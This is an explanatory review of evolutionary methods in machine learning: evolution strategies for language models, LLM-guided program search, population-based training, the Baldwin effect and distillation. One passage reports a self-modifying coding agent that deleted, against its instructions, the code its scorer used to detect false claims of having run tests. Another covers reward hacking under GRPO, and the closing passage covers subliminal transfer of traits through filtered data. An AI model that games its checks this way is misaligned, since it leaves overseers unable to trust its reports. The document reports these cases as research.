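Every method had the same number of training evaluations. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same ES settings for all of them, which strengthens the result. Sarkar and colleagues also found an advantage on Countdown, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% with their method and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time.

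Later comparisons found a smaller gap. Hoy and colleagues trained a newer model with four billion parameters, on 200 examples for each of four tasks:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

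*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies (ES), using the same amount of computation for each. GRPO did better when the model had a single attempt, but ES did better when it had many. The figures below are percentages averaged over several benchmarks. The first three models were trained on grade-school mathematics and the last on harder problems.

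| Model | Base, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | ES, pass@1 | Base, pass@32 | GRPO, pass@32 | ES, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

Ba and colleagues' explanation starts from differences between the copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%. If each makes one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. Two attempts by a single model with the same average success rate, 50%, have only a 75% chance. The finished product is one network, so it keeps this advantage only if the averaging step preserves it, which they prove it does under certain conditions. The measured gains over the base models were mostly small,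 and the 7-billion-parameter model became slightly worse on a single attempt.

In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, the total change in the weights was also 87 to 107 times as large under ES as under GRPO. They explain most of it as a random walk. Many directions in weight space hardly affect the reward, so nothing corrects the noise there, and it accumulates. Their theory predicts a total change of √(*α*²*dT*/*N*) after *T* steps. With their settings (*α* = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and *d* of about four billion weights), this gives 86.6 after 100 steps and 173.2 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. The random walk corresponds to neutral drift in biology, the random accumulation of changes that make no difference to fitness.

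Consistent with this account, Ba and colleagues could undo most of the weight changes with little effect on performance, as long as they undid the small ones. Hoy and colleagues also tested networks at points between the ES and GRPO solutions, and these performed about as well as the two solutions themselves.

Changes that don't improve the reward may still damage other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports severe losses of earlier abilities. After training on all four tasks in turn, Hoy and colleagues' ES model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while their GRPO model rose to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Ba and colleagues found that abilities outside the training task mostly survived, and they suspect that the severe forgetting came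 from overfitting a small training set. The size of the weight change alone therefore doesn't predict how much a model forgets.

### Why so few random changes are enough

One possible reason 30 copies suffice is that improvements are common among small changes to a well-trained model's weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured this by adding random noise to the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of changes that improved performance on a task rose with model size, though most of these variants were better at one task and worse at others. Consistent with this, Ba and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered reward by 3.5 percentage points for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.3 for one with three billion.

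Gan and Isola then tried a single round of blind variation and selection. They generated up to 5,000 random variants, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES for the same amount of training computation, but it needed 50 times as much computation to answer a question.

It is doubtful how much of this success came from finding better networks. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the weights alone and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. They also let 50 ordinary samples from the unchanged model vote, with no selection at all. Their results for one model with seven billion parameters were:

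| Task | Unchanged model | Vote of ordinary samples | Vote of selected weight variants | Vote of selected token preferences | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 68.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 62.0% |
| Chemical reactions | 28.6% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 31.9% |

Voting alone explains most of the gain on Countdown and MATH-500. Selection mattered more for the chemistry task and for weaker models, where it removed unreliable voters. The last column shows results from averaging the variants' weights into one network, and it suggests that a single round of averaging keeps little of what the variants could do together. Evolution strategies have to repeat the averaging over many rounds to make much progress. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that better networks are common near trained weights, and the results from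 evolution strategies come from single networks, so they can't be due to voting.

### Selection for tolerance of mutation

A network in an evolution strategy succeeds only if its perturbed copies do well, and this favours solutions that tolerate mutation. Noise lowers the average score near a peak, and lowers it more if the peak is sharp. For a peak of height *h* and sharpness *c*, the copies' average score is about *h* − ½*cσ*². Compare a sharp peak with *h* = 10 and *c* = 8 with a broad one with *h* = 9 and *c* = 1:

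| Noise, σ | Average score on the sharp peak | Average score on the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.96 | 8.995 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 8.875 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

The sharp peak is better when there is little noise, and the broad peak is better when *σ* is above about 0.53. Gradient descent on the exact score doesn't have this bias toward broad peaks, though noise from small batches can have a similar effect.

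In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues ran an experiment on a network with nearly 167,000 weights. Qiu and colleagues write that Lehman's team optimised the network with evolution strategies (ES) and, separately, with a conventional estimate of the gradient at a single point. The networks optimised with ES lost less performance when Lehman's team later perturbed their weights.

The same effect occurs in evolving populations. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues reported competitions between digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. The faster copiers won at low mutation rates, but at high rates they could lose to slower programs whose mutated offspring still worked, which the researchers called "survival of the flattest". Suppose one strain makes ten offspring and another makes six. If nearly all the offspring work, the first strain wins. If mutations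 ruin 80% of the first strain's offspring but only 50% of the second's, the first is left with two working offspring and the second with three, so the second strain wins.

A genetic algorithm can also produce this effect if it mutates every survivor. If it carries the best network over unchanged, as many versions do, that network can stay on a narrow peak indefinitely.

A network that tolerates mutation does not necessarily generalise well. Kucharavy and colleagues compare a flat peak to redundancy in a genome, where several parts can do the same job. They trained digit recognisers on eight of the ten digits and then introduced the other two. Networks in flatter regions coped better with noisy images, but they neither did better on the new digits nor learned them faster. But the researchers obtained flatter regions partly by hiding random parts of the input during training, which could directly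 protect against noisy images.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging also makes ES less prone to reward hacking. They rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether the answers were right. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to its starting version. ES never did, even without the penalty. They reason that a hacked solution usually has no other high-scoring solutions near it, so its perturbed copies score badly. This should hold for hacks that need precise weights, but a hack that works across a wide region would benefit from averaging just as a legitimate solution would. One task with four runs per setting is too little evidence to tell how common such hacks are.

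Width also affects what random mutation finds. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) attributes Gan and Isola's results to the size of the region in which a model shows a given behaviour. A random change of fixed size lands in a wide region fairly often but almost never in a narrow one. Random mutation and the averaging of scores therefore both favour behaviours that many nearby networks share.

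### Programs that language models rewrite

Random mutation works much worse on program text than on weights. Deleting one bracket can stop a program from running, so the fitness landscape is extremely rugged. A language model trained on a large amount of code can propose changes that usually run and often address the problem.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, was an early success. It showed a language model a few of the better programs found so far and asked for an improved one. A separate program ran each proposal and scored it. FunSearch kept its programs in several isolated groups so that one good early program couldn't take over the whole search. Its best-known result was a cap set, a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line. The set had 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

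AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extended the idea from single functions to whole files of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

These systems pass on program text. The language model's weights stay the same, however many of its proposals succeed. Programs are copied exactly except where the model edits them, so improvements can accumulate over many generations, as they can in a genetic algorithm. Unlike most animals, a program can have more than two parents, because the model often sees several earlier programs at once and can borrow from all of them.

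The variation is guided, because the instructions describe the goal and the model proposes changes to suit it. A request for a slower program would bring different edits from a request for a faster one. The edits are not blind even if the model's knowledge came from earlier trial and error, as Campbell would argue. Many proposals still fail despite this guidance, and these systems depend on scoring to discard them.

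The AlphaEvolve paper compares the full system with versions that had one part removed or weakened, on matrix multiplication and on a geometry problem about packing spheres. One version gave the language model the same starting program every time, so that no improvement could build on another. Others left helpful context out of the instructions or used only a small language model. All of them did worse. Both cumulative selection and the quality of the guidance therefore mattered, although two problems are too few to show which matters more in general.

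The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the same kind of search to coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. An agent proposes changes to its own code, and the changed version becomes its offspring if it can still edit programs. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying language model stayed the same.

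The system stores old agents in an archive and can build on any of them. It favours parents with high scores and few offspring, but it can also choose weaker agents. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only the current best would have lost that lineage. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, the final score was well below the full system's. It was also lower when they kept the archive but had the original agent make every change, so that improvements in editing code could not help with later edits. A language model wrote the changes in both tests, so neither removed the model's guidance.

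An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues described later in 2025, therefore rates an agent by its descendants' performance. This is closer to the biological idea of fitness than a benchmark score is, because it depends on the success of a lineage. TTT-Discover, a 2026 method, trains the language model by reinforcement learning during the search, so successful attempts alter both the stored programs and the source of later variation.

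Guided variation doesn't ensure that a search finds what its designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from claiming to have run tests that they had never run. The scoring program looked for special markers in an agent's log to check whether it had used its tools. One variant removed the code that printed the markers, although the instructions forbade this, and the scoring program could no longer detect false claims. The variant's score rose even though the problem hadn't been fixed. Blind mutation could also delete a few lines of code, so the failure came from the scoring. But a language model can also write elaborate changes that satisfy a faulty score and that random mutation would practically never produce.

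## Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) applies gradient descent and evolutionary selection to the same networks. Many networks train in parallel by gradient descent, and at intervals the method replaces the weights of the weaker ones with those of the stronger ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced PBT in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to automate the choice of hyperparameters. These are training settings, such as the learning rate, that gradient descent does not adjust.

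### How the algorithm works

A simple way to tune hyperparameters is to train many networks with different settings and keep the best one at the end. Population-based training (PBT) also starts from random weights and settings, but it compares the networks' scores during the run. In the most successful version, a network in the bottom 20% of the population copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random network in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8 at random and continues training. If this step were applied to a whole population of 40 at once, the worst 8 networks would be replaced, the best 8 would have two copies each on average, counting the original, and the other 24 would continue as before.

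Jaderberg and colleagues also tried drawing new hyperparameters from the original range. For image generators, they made larger changes, multiplying hyperparameters by 2.0 or 0.5. Gradient descent still makes most of the changes to the weights. In a translation experiment, for example, each network trained for 400,000 steps and could copy another only once every 2,000 steps, so it could copy at most 200 times.

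The score that decides which networks to copy can differ from the loss that gradient descent reduces. In the translation experiment, the score was BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that training can't usually optimise directly. A toy example in the paper shows why this helps. Performance is 1.2 − (*a*² + *b*²), where *a* and *b* are a network's weights, so it is best when both are zero. Two networks start with *a* = *b* = 0.9. Gradient descent adjusts only *a* in one and only *b* in the other, so each network alone gets stuck at a performance of about 0.4. When the weaker network copied the stronger one every four steps and slightly changed its direction of training, they reached the optimum, with most of the improvement coming from the copying.

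### Inherited learning, blind settings and selective copying

PBT is Lamarckian in the sense that it passes on acquired traits, because a copy starts with everything its parent has learned. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) also compares PBT to Lamarckian evolution, but notes that it copies the learned weights without mutating them. New variation in the weights comes from gradient descent, so it is guided.

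When a game-playing network finds a reward by luck, it learns from the reward and its copies inherit what it learned, so a lucky discovery can become a lasting advantage. Jaderberg and colleagues think the spread of such discoveries is one reason PBT works.

Hyperparameters vary blindly once the developers have chosen the starting range, often from experience. Later changes would be made the same way if the population copied its worst networks instead of its best. These changes can still be biased in one direction. Multiplying a setting by 1.2 and then by 0.8 leaves it at 0.96 of its original value, so without selection a typical setting would shrink by about 4% for every such pair of changes. This bias can't explain why learning rates fell during the image-generation experiment, because that experiment used factors of 2.0 and 0.5, which cancel exactly.

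The copying in population-based training is selection in the full sense, as in a genetic algorithm. The networks also form real lineages, which Jaderberg and colleagues drew as family trees for two experiments. In both, every final network descended from a single initial one, although several large branches had survived for a long time. A common ancestor is weak evidence of selection by itself, because even random copying eventually leaves only one lineage. The copying rule is better evidence because it favours high scores.

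The Price equation can separate the effects of copying and learning. Suppose four networks each have a single weight, with values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and higher values perform better. Each weight gains 0.5 in training, and then a copy of the best network replaces the worst.

| Weight before training | Weight after training | Copies left | Contribution to the next population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | none |
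| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

The mean rises from 2.5 to 3.75, a change of 1.25. The selection term is (0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/4 − 2.5, or 0.75. The transmission term is the inherited learning, (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0)/4, or 0.5.

When some networks learn faster than others, the transmission term can include selection for fast learning. If the third network gained 3 instead of 0.5, it would finish at 6 and replace the worst network. The selection term would be 0.5 and the transmission term 1.75, but the average gain across all four networks would be only 1.125. Frank shows that, in general, the transmission term is the sum of an average change and a covariance between fitness and change. Here the covariance is the other 0.625, which arises because the fastest learner would leave the most copies.

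### Results and cost

PBT improved on strong alternatives in all five areas where Jaderberg and colleagues tested it. The alternative was a random search with the same number of networks for the games, and a carefully tuned schedule for translation and image generation.

| Task | Networks | Alternative | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in a 3D world | 40 | 93% of human performance | 106% |
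| Four Atari games | 80 | 147% of human performance | 181% |
| Six small StarCraft II tasks | 30 | 36% of human performance | 39% |
| English to German translation (BLEU) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

PBT did worse with small populations. With 80 networks, it raised the best score on Ms. Pac-Man from 6,506 to 9,001. With 10, it scored 5,509, slightly below random search's 5,635. The copying is greedy, so a small population can lose its diversity before it finds good settings. Jaderberg and colleagues saw consistent gains with 20 to 40 networks.

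They also tested whether copying weights or copying hyperparameters mattered more, using 20 networks on four DeepMind Lab levels. These are the scores:

| Level | Random search | PBT on hyperparameters only | PBT on weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match memory task | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Coloured horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
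| Maze with a random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT beat random search on all four levels, but copying only weights or only hyperparameters often did worse than random search. Perhaps hyperparameters that suit a well-trained network don't suit a weaker one that copies them without the weights.

PBT also finds a schedule for changing settings during training. In the translation experiment, the learning rate started low, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then declined, much like the schedule experts had tuned by hand. On DeepMind Lab, using PBT's final settings from the start worked less well than letting the settings change during training.

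The main drawback is the computation needed to train many networks at once. In a later ImageNet experiment by two of the same researchers, one run took about 4 days on a single core of a specialised chip, so a population of 50 took about 200 core-days. In 2025 and 2026 this still makes PBT better suited to models that developers can train by the dozen, such as game-playing agents, than to the largest language models. Frank's 2025 paper gives replacing weaker agents with copies of stronger ones as an example of learning at two levels, and likens it to selection between groups.

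### Predicting which settings will work

A variant called Population-Based Bandits (PB2) replaces the blind changes to hyperparameters with guided ones. As Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020) explain in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, weak networks still copy the weights of strong ones, but they no longer copy and perturb their settings. PB2 records how much each network improved with each combination of settings. It fits a statistical model to these records, giving less weight to old ones because the best settings change during training. For any new combination, the model gives a predicted improvement and a measure of uncertainty. PB2 chooses the combination with the highest value of

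predicted improvement + *k* × uncertainty

where *k* sets how much it favours unfamiliar settings. If *k* = 1, a combination with a predicted improvement of 4 and an uncertainty of 3 beats one with 5 and 1. The choice is therefore guided without always following the best prediction. It also ends the inheritance of hyperparameters from parent to copy, since the new settings come from the records of the whole population.

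Guidance helped most when the population was small. With four networks on each of four simulated control tasks, PB2 beat PBT by 24%, 48% and 57% on three tasks and lost by 8% on the simplest. PBT also did worse than random search on those three tasks. With eight networks, PB2 led by only 5% and 11% on the two tasks tested. Parker-Holder and colleagues also made one task harder by allowing very inefficient settings. PB2 still scored 203, while PBT, which has to move through the range of settings in small random steps, scored −12.

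However, the original PB2 is only partly guided. According to *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021), it still picks at random when a setting is a category rather than a number. Its predictions are also useful only while the effects of settings stay similar over time. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that PB2's average shortfall from the best settings shrinks towards zero over a long run if these effects change slowly, but the guarantee does not hold if they change completely from one interval to the next.

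### Quick gains and later ones

Both PBT and PB2 favour settings that improve performance quickly. Parker-Holder and colleagues argue that maximising the improvement in each interval maximises final performance, because the improvements add up to it. But this assumes that a choice made now doesn't reduce the improvements available later, which is often false for the learning rate. Lowering it usually improves performance immediately, but good schedules keep it high for much of training. Suppose one network lowers its learning rate early, scores 68% at the next comparison and would finish at 72%. Another keeps a high rate, scores 60% and would finish at 76%. PBT may overwrite the second network with the first and lose the better final result.

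*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) addresses this problem with a method called FIRE PBT. It divides the population into groups arranged in a chain. Networks in the last group are ranked by current performance, as in ordinary PBT. Networks in earlier groups are ranked by how quickly they would improve with the settings used by the next group. To measure this, a separate worker copies a network's weights and trains for a while with the settings of the best network in the next group. FIRE PBT then compares the resulting learning curves over stretches where performance is similar, so that a weak network isn't ranked higher merely because it has more room to improve. If the worker is improving significantly faster than the network whose settings it used, FIRE PBT copies the worker's weights into that network.

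On the ImageNet image-recognition test, schedules found by PBT gave an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.5% for FIRE PBT and 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. In FIRE PBT, as in PBT, variation in hyperparameters is blind and copies inherit learned weights, but fitness in the earlier groups depends on expected future performance as well as present performance. The method relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar performance and settings, the one improving faster will finish higher. The ImageNet result supports this assumption for learning rates, but the assumption could fail where a network improves quickly and then stalls.

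### Evolved internal rewards

Selection in PBT can also act on what a network learns to pursue. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes agents that played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena, using only screen pixels and game points. A team wins or loses only at the end of a match, so it is hard to tell from the result which of thousands of actions mattered. Each agent therefore also had its own internal reward for events during play, such as capturing a flag.

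The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that training had two levels. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's weights to earn more of its internal reward. Population-based training replaced weak agents with stronger ones and changed the internal rewards and hyperparameters. If one agent's internal reward favoured capturing flags and another's favoured chasing opponents, each would get better at the behaviour its reward favoured, and selection would keep whichever behaviour produced the stronger agent. The trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

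An internal reward can spread even if it differs from the outcome that selection favours, as long as it produces behaviour that does well in the matches the agents play. Population-based training copies an agent's reward and weights together, so a mediocre reward might also spread because the agent's weights are unusually good.

### The Baldwin effect

A procedure can discard the learned weights and pass on only the starting weights and hyperparameters. Learning still affects which networks reproduce, because the procedure scores them after training. This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. In the earlier example where the third network gains 3, that network still leaves two copies, but they start again at 3. The next population starts at 2, 3, 3 and 4, with a mean of 3 instead of 4.75. The selection term accounts for the whole increase of 0.5.

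Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the best-known demonstration in 1987. Their simulated organisms had 20 genes, and only one combination of settings was useful. A gene could be fixed at the right setting, fixed at the wrong one or left open, and each organism tried random settings for its open genes during its lifetime. Offspring inherited the original genes, including the open ones, even if the parent had found the right combination.

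Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection has nothing to follow. Learning gives partial solutions an advantage. If all the fixed genes are right and an organism makes 1,000 guesses, its chance of success is:

| Genes left open | Chance that one guess is right | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
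| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | almost 100% |

Organisms with more correct genes therefore tend to leave more offspring, and genes gradually take over what earlier generations had to learn. Frank describes learning as turning a single point of success into a slope that selection can climb. But an organism with even one wrongly fixed gene can't succeed. At the start, each gene had a 25% chance of being wrong, so only about one organism in 315 had none wrong.

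The size of this advantage depends on the starting conditions. According to Fernando and colleagues, Santos and colleagues (2015) found that learning gave no advantage on average when the population without learning started with half its genes right, half wrong and none open. Two of the same researchers later confirmed that evolution with learning was significantly faster under Hinton and Nowlan's original conditions. The experiment shows that the effect is possible, but searching for one combination of 20 genes is far simpler than training a network.

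The amount of learning also affects how fast networks evolve. In 1991 Ron Keesing and David Stork evolved the starting weights of networks that recognised digits. With too little training, the fitness landscape stayed rugged. With too much, a network could do well from almost any starting point, so selection only weakly favoured one over another. Evolution was faster when the amount of training varied at random, because some networks always had too little time to make up for a poor start.

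### When tasks vary

In Hinton and Nowlan's model the right answer never changed, so fixed genes could replace learning. Fernando and colleagues studied networks that faced a range of tasks. In one test, a network had five gradient steps to fit a wave whose height and position changed from task to task, so no fixed network could fit them all. Evolution produced starting weights that already traced a wave, and the five steps then adjusted that wave to fit the task.

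MAML uses gradients, rather than evolution, to find starting weights from which a network can learn quickly. Like the evolutionary method, it discards the learned weights, but it calculates how changing the starting weights would affect performance after learning. It can improve a single set of starting weights without a population, so it selects for readiness to learn only in a loose sense. When the two methods were compared, the evolved networks achieved similar accuracy, although MAML used data more efficiently in simple cases.

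Fernando and colleagues used populations of 500 networks to control a simulated cheetah, and compared three methods. In the first, offspring inherited the weights their parents had learned. In the second, they inherited only the weights their parents had started with. In the third, the networks evolved without learning. When the cheetah had to match a target speed, inheriting learned weights worked best and evolution without learning worked worst. When it had to run forwards and backwards in alternating trials, inheriting only starting weights worked best. The cheetahs that inherited learned weights could only run backwards, and did even worse than those that never learned.

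Part of the difference came from the design of the trials. Networks in the Lamarckian group passed their learned weights to their offspring and also kept them from one trial to the next, while those in the Baldwinian group returned to their starting weights before each trial. The target speed rose in small steps, so the weights learned for one speed were a good start for the next, but running backwards was poor preparation for running forwards. The forwards and backwards comparison also had only five evolutionary runs in total, so it is better evidence that the kind of inheritance can matter than of how much it usually matters.

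On that task, the learning rates also evolved upward, to between 0.005 and 0.01, where networks inherited only starting weights (Baldwinian inheritance), and downward, to 0.00001, where they inherited learned ones (Lamarckian inheritance). This is probably because a Baldwinian lineage has to learn again in every lifetime, so fast learning remains useful, while a Lamarckian lineage has to find a good solution only once, after which large steps can do more harm than good.

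### Lamarckian and Baldwinian networks compared

Castillo, Arenas and colleagues, in *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of inheritance on fixed tasks. They evolved the starting weights, size and learning settings of small networks, with populations of 200 over 300 generations. The tasks were to identify types of glass from their chemical composition and to approximate a mathematical curve. The figures are averages, with the spread between runs after the ±. Size is the number of weights, and the last column gives the number of generations before the best network appeared.

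| Task | Inheritance | Error | Size | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Learned weights (Lamarckian) | 32% ± 2 | 59 ± 28 | 52 ± 54 |
| Glass | Starting weights (Baldwinian) | 31% ± 2 | 112 ± 62 | 119 ± 55 |
| Curve | Learned weights (Lamarckian) | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 18 ± 8 | 34 ± 28 |
| Curve | Starting weights (Baldwinian) | 0.086 ± 0.004 | 85 ± 27 | 97 ± 81 |

Lamarckian inheritance found its best networks in less than half as many generations as the Baldwinian method. The Baldwinian networks had slightly lower errors, but the differences were small compared with the spread between runs. Castillo and colleagues found that a good Lamarckian network often appeared early and dominated the population, which then stopped improving. They recommend Lamarckian inheritance when speed matters and the problem has few poor solutions where the search could get stuck.

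The difference in size is harder to interpret because the two versions used different fitness rules. When networks were equally accurate, the Lamarckian version favored the smaller one. The Baldwinian version favored the one that had been more accurate before training, and used size only if they were still tied. The Baldwinian version therefore selected less strongly for small networks and directly rewarded good starting weights.

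Earlier comparisons of Lamarckian and Baldwinian inheritance also gave conflicting results about which is better. Castillo and colleagues cite one in which the two worked equally well, one in which only Baldwinian inheritance found the best solution, and one in which only Lamarckian inheritance helped.

When networks inherit learned weights, each generation continues where the last one stopped, so selection generally favours networks that already solve the task. If they instead inherit only starting points, selection favours networks that learn easily, provided that the tasks vary. If the task stays the same and learning carries a fitness penalty, the Baldwin effect can favour networks that hardly need to learn. PBT passes on learned weights, and Fernando and colleagues point out that it does not reward networks for adapting easily to many tasks. FIRE PBT does reward the capacity to improve,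 but only on the current task.

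## Distillation from one model to another

Population-based training passes on what a network has learned by copying its weights, whereas distillation passes on behaviour by training one model, the student, to give the same outputs as another, the teacher. The two models may differ in size, design and every weight. Developers often use distillation to make a small model that behaves like a large one but costs less to run.

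### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that it is more useful to think of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs than to identify it with the weights, as people tend to do. In ordinary training, a network that classifies images is given only the right label for each image. A teacher supplies a probability for every label, including the wrong ones. For a picture of a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. These differences show the student how the teacher generalises.

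Because a good teacher is nearly certain of most answers, its smaller probabilities hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities by dividing the network's scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example with three labels, where a temperature of 3 turns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The student's loss is

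loss = −*T*² Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's softened probability for label *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. The factor *T*² is there because softening shrinks the gradients. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the student in the example had 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a gradient step would raise its first score and lower the other two, in proportion to the differences of +0.14, −0.08 and −0.06. Developers often add the ordinary loss for the right label, with a smaller weight.

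Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when they also trained it to match the large one's outputs. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the smaller network. After they corrected its overall tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

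### A form of cultural inheritance

Like population-based training, distillation is Lamarckian, because the teacher passes on what it learned during its own training. Most animals produce eggs and sperm from a separate line of cells, the germ line, so skills and injuries acquired during life don't reach their offspring. Distillation has no such barrier, and anything about the teacher can be passed to the student as long as it affects the teacher's outputs.

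A student can also have many teachers. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network classified about 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and the average of their predictions reached 61.1%. A single student trained to match that average reached 60.8%. Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks avoids the problem explained earlier, that averaging their weights can produce a poor network.

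Distillation is closer to cultural transmission than to biological reproduction. An apprentice watches a cook and builds the skill in their own brain, without receiving any part of the cook's brain. Apprentices can also learn from several people, including people their own age. However, cultural variation is often guided towards what works, whereas the distillation loss guides the student towards the teacher's answer whether or not it is right.

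### How closely students match their teachers

A student can perform well without having copied its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured students' performance separately from their fidelity, which is how closely they match their teachers. They often gave student and teacher the same design, so a perfect copy was possible. On handwritten digits, students with enough training images agreed with their teachers on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even with many additional images. These students were more accurate than their teacher when they had few training images, and became less accurate as they agreed with it more.

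Even these figures overstate how much the student learned from its teacher, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of images. Stanton and colleagues therefore looked at students of a different teacher, which often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did. A biologist would attribute much of this resemblance to convergence rather than common descent.

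The main obstacle was the training. One student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and on only 83% after 5,000 passes through the data. Stanton and colleagues then started students from mixtures of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students given a quarter or less of the teacher's final weights still had low agreement after training, but those given three eighths reached nearly 100%. Starting students from the teacher's initial weights did not help. They agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from other random weights.

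*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly revised this picture by comparing distilled students with students trained on ordinary labels, using various amounts of data. The more a student agreed with its teacher, the more it gained from distillation, especially on small data sets, although agreement never reached 100%. Students therefore seem to benefit from what they copy. But distillation is a much looser form of inheritance than copying weights, and a teacher's unusual strengths may disappear in a single generation.

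### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Students can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest. The student's training data doesn't include the instruction about cats, but the student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. The teacher's weights don't change in this version, so a temporary instruction to the teacher can produce a lasting trait in the student.

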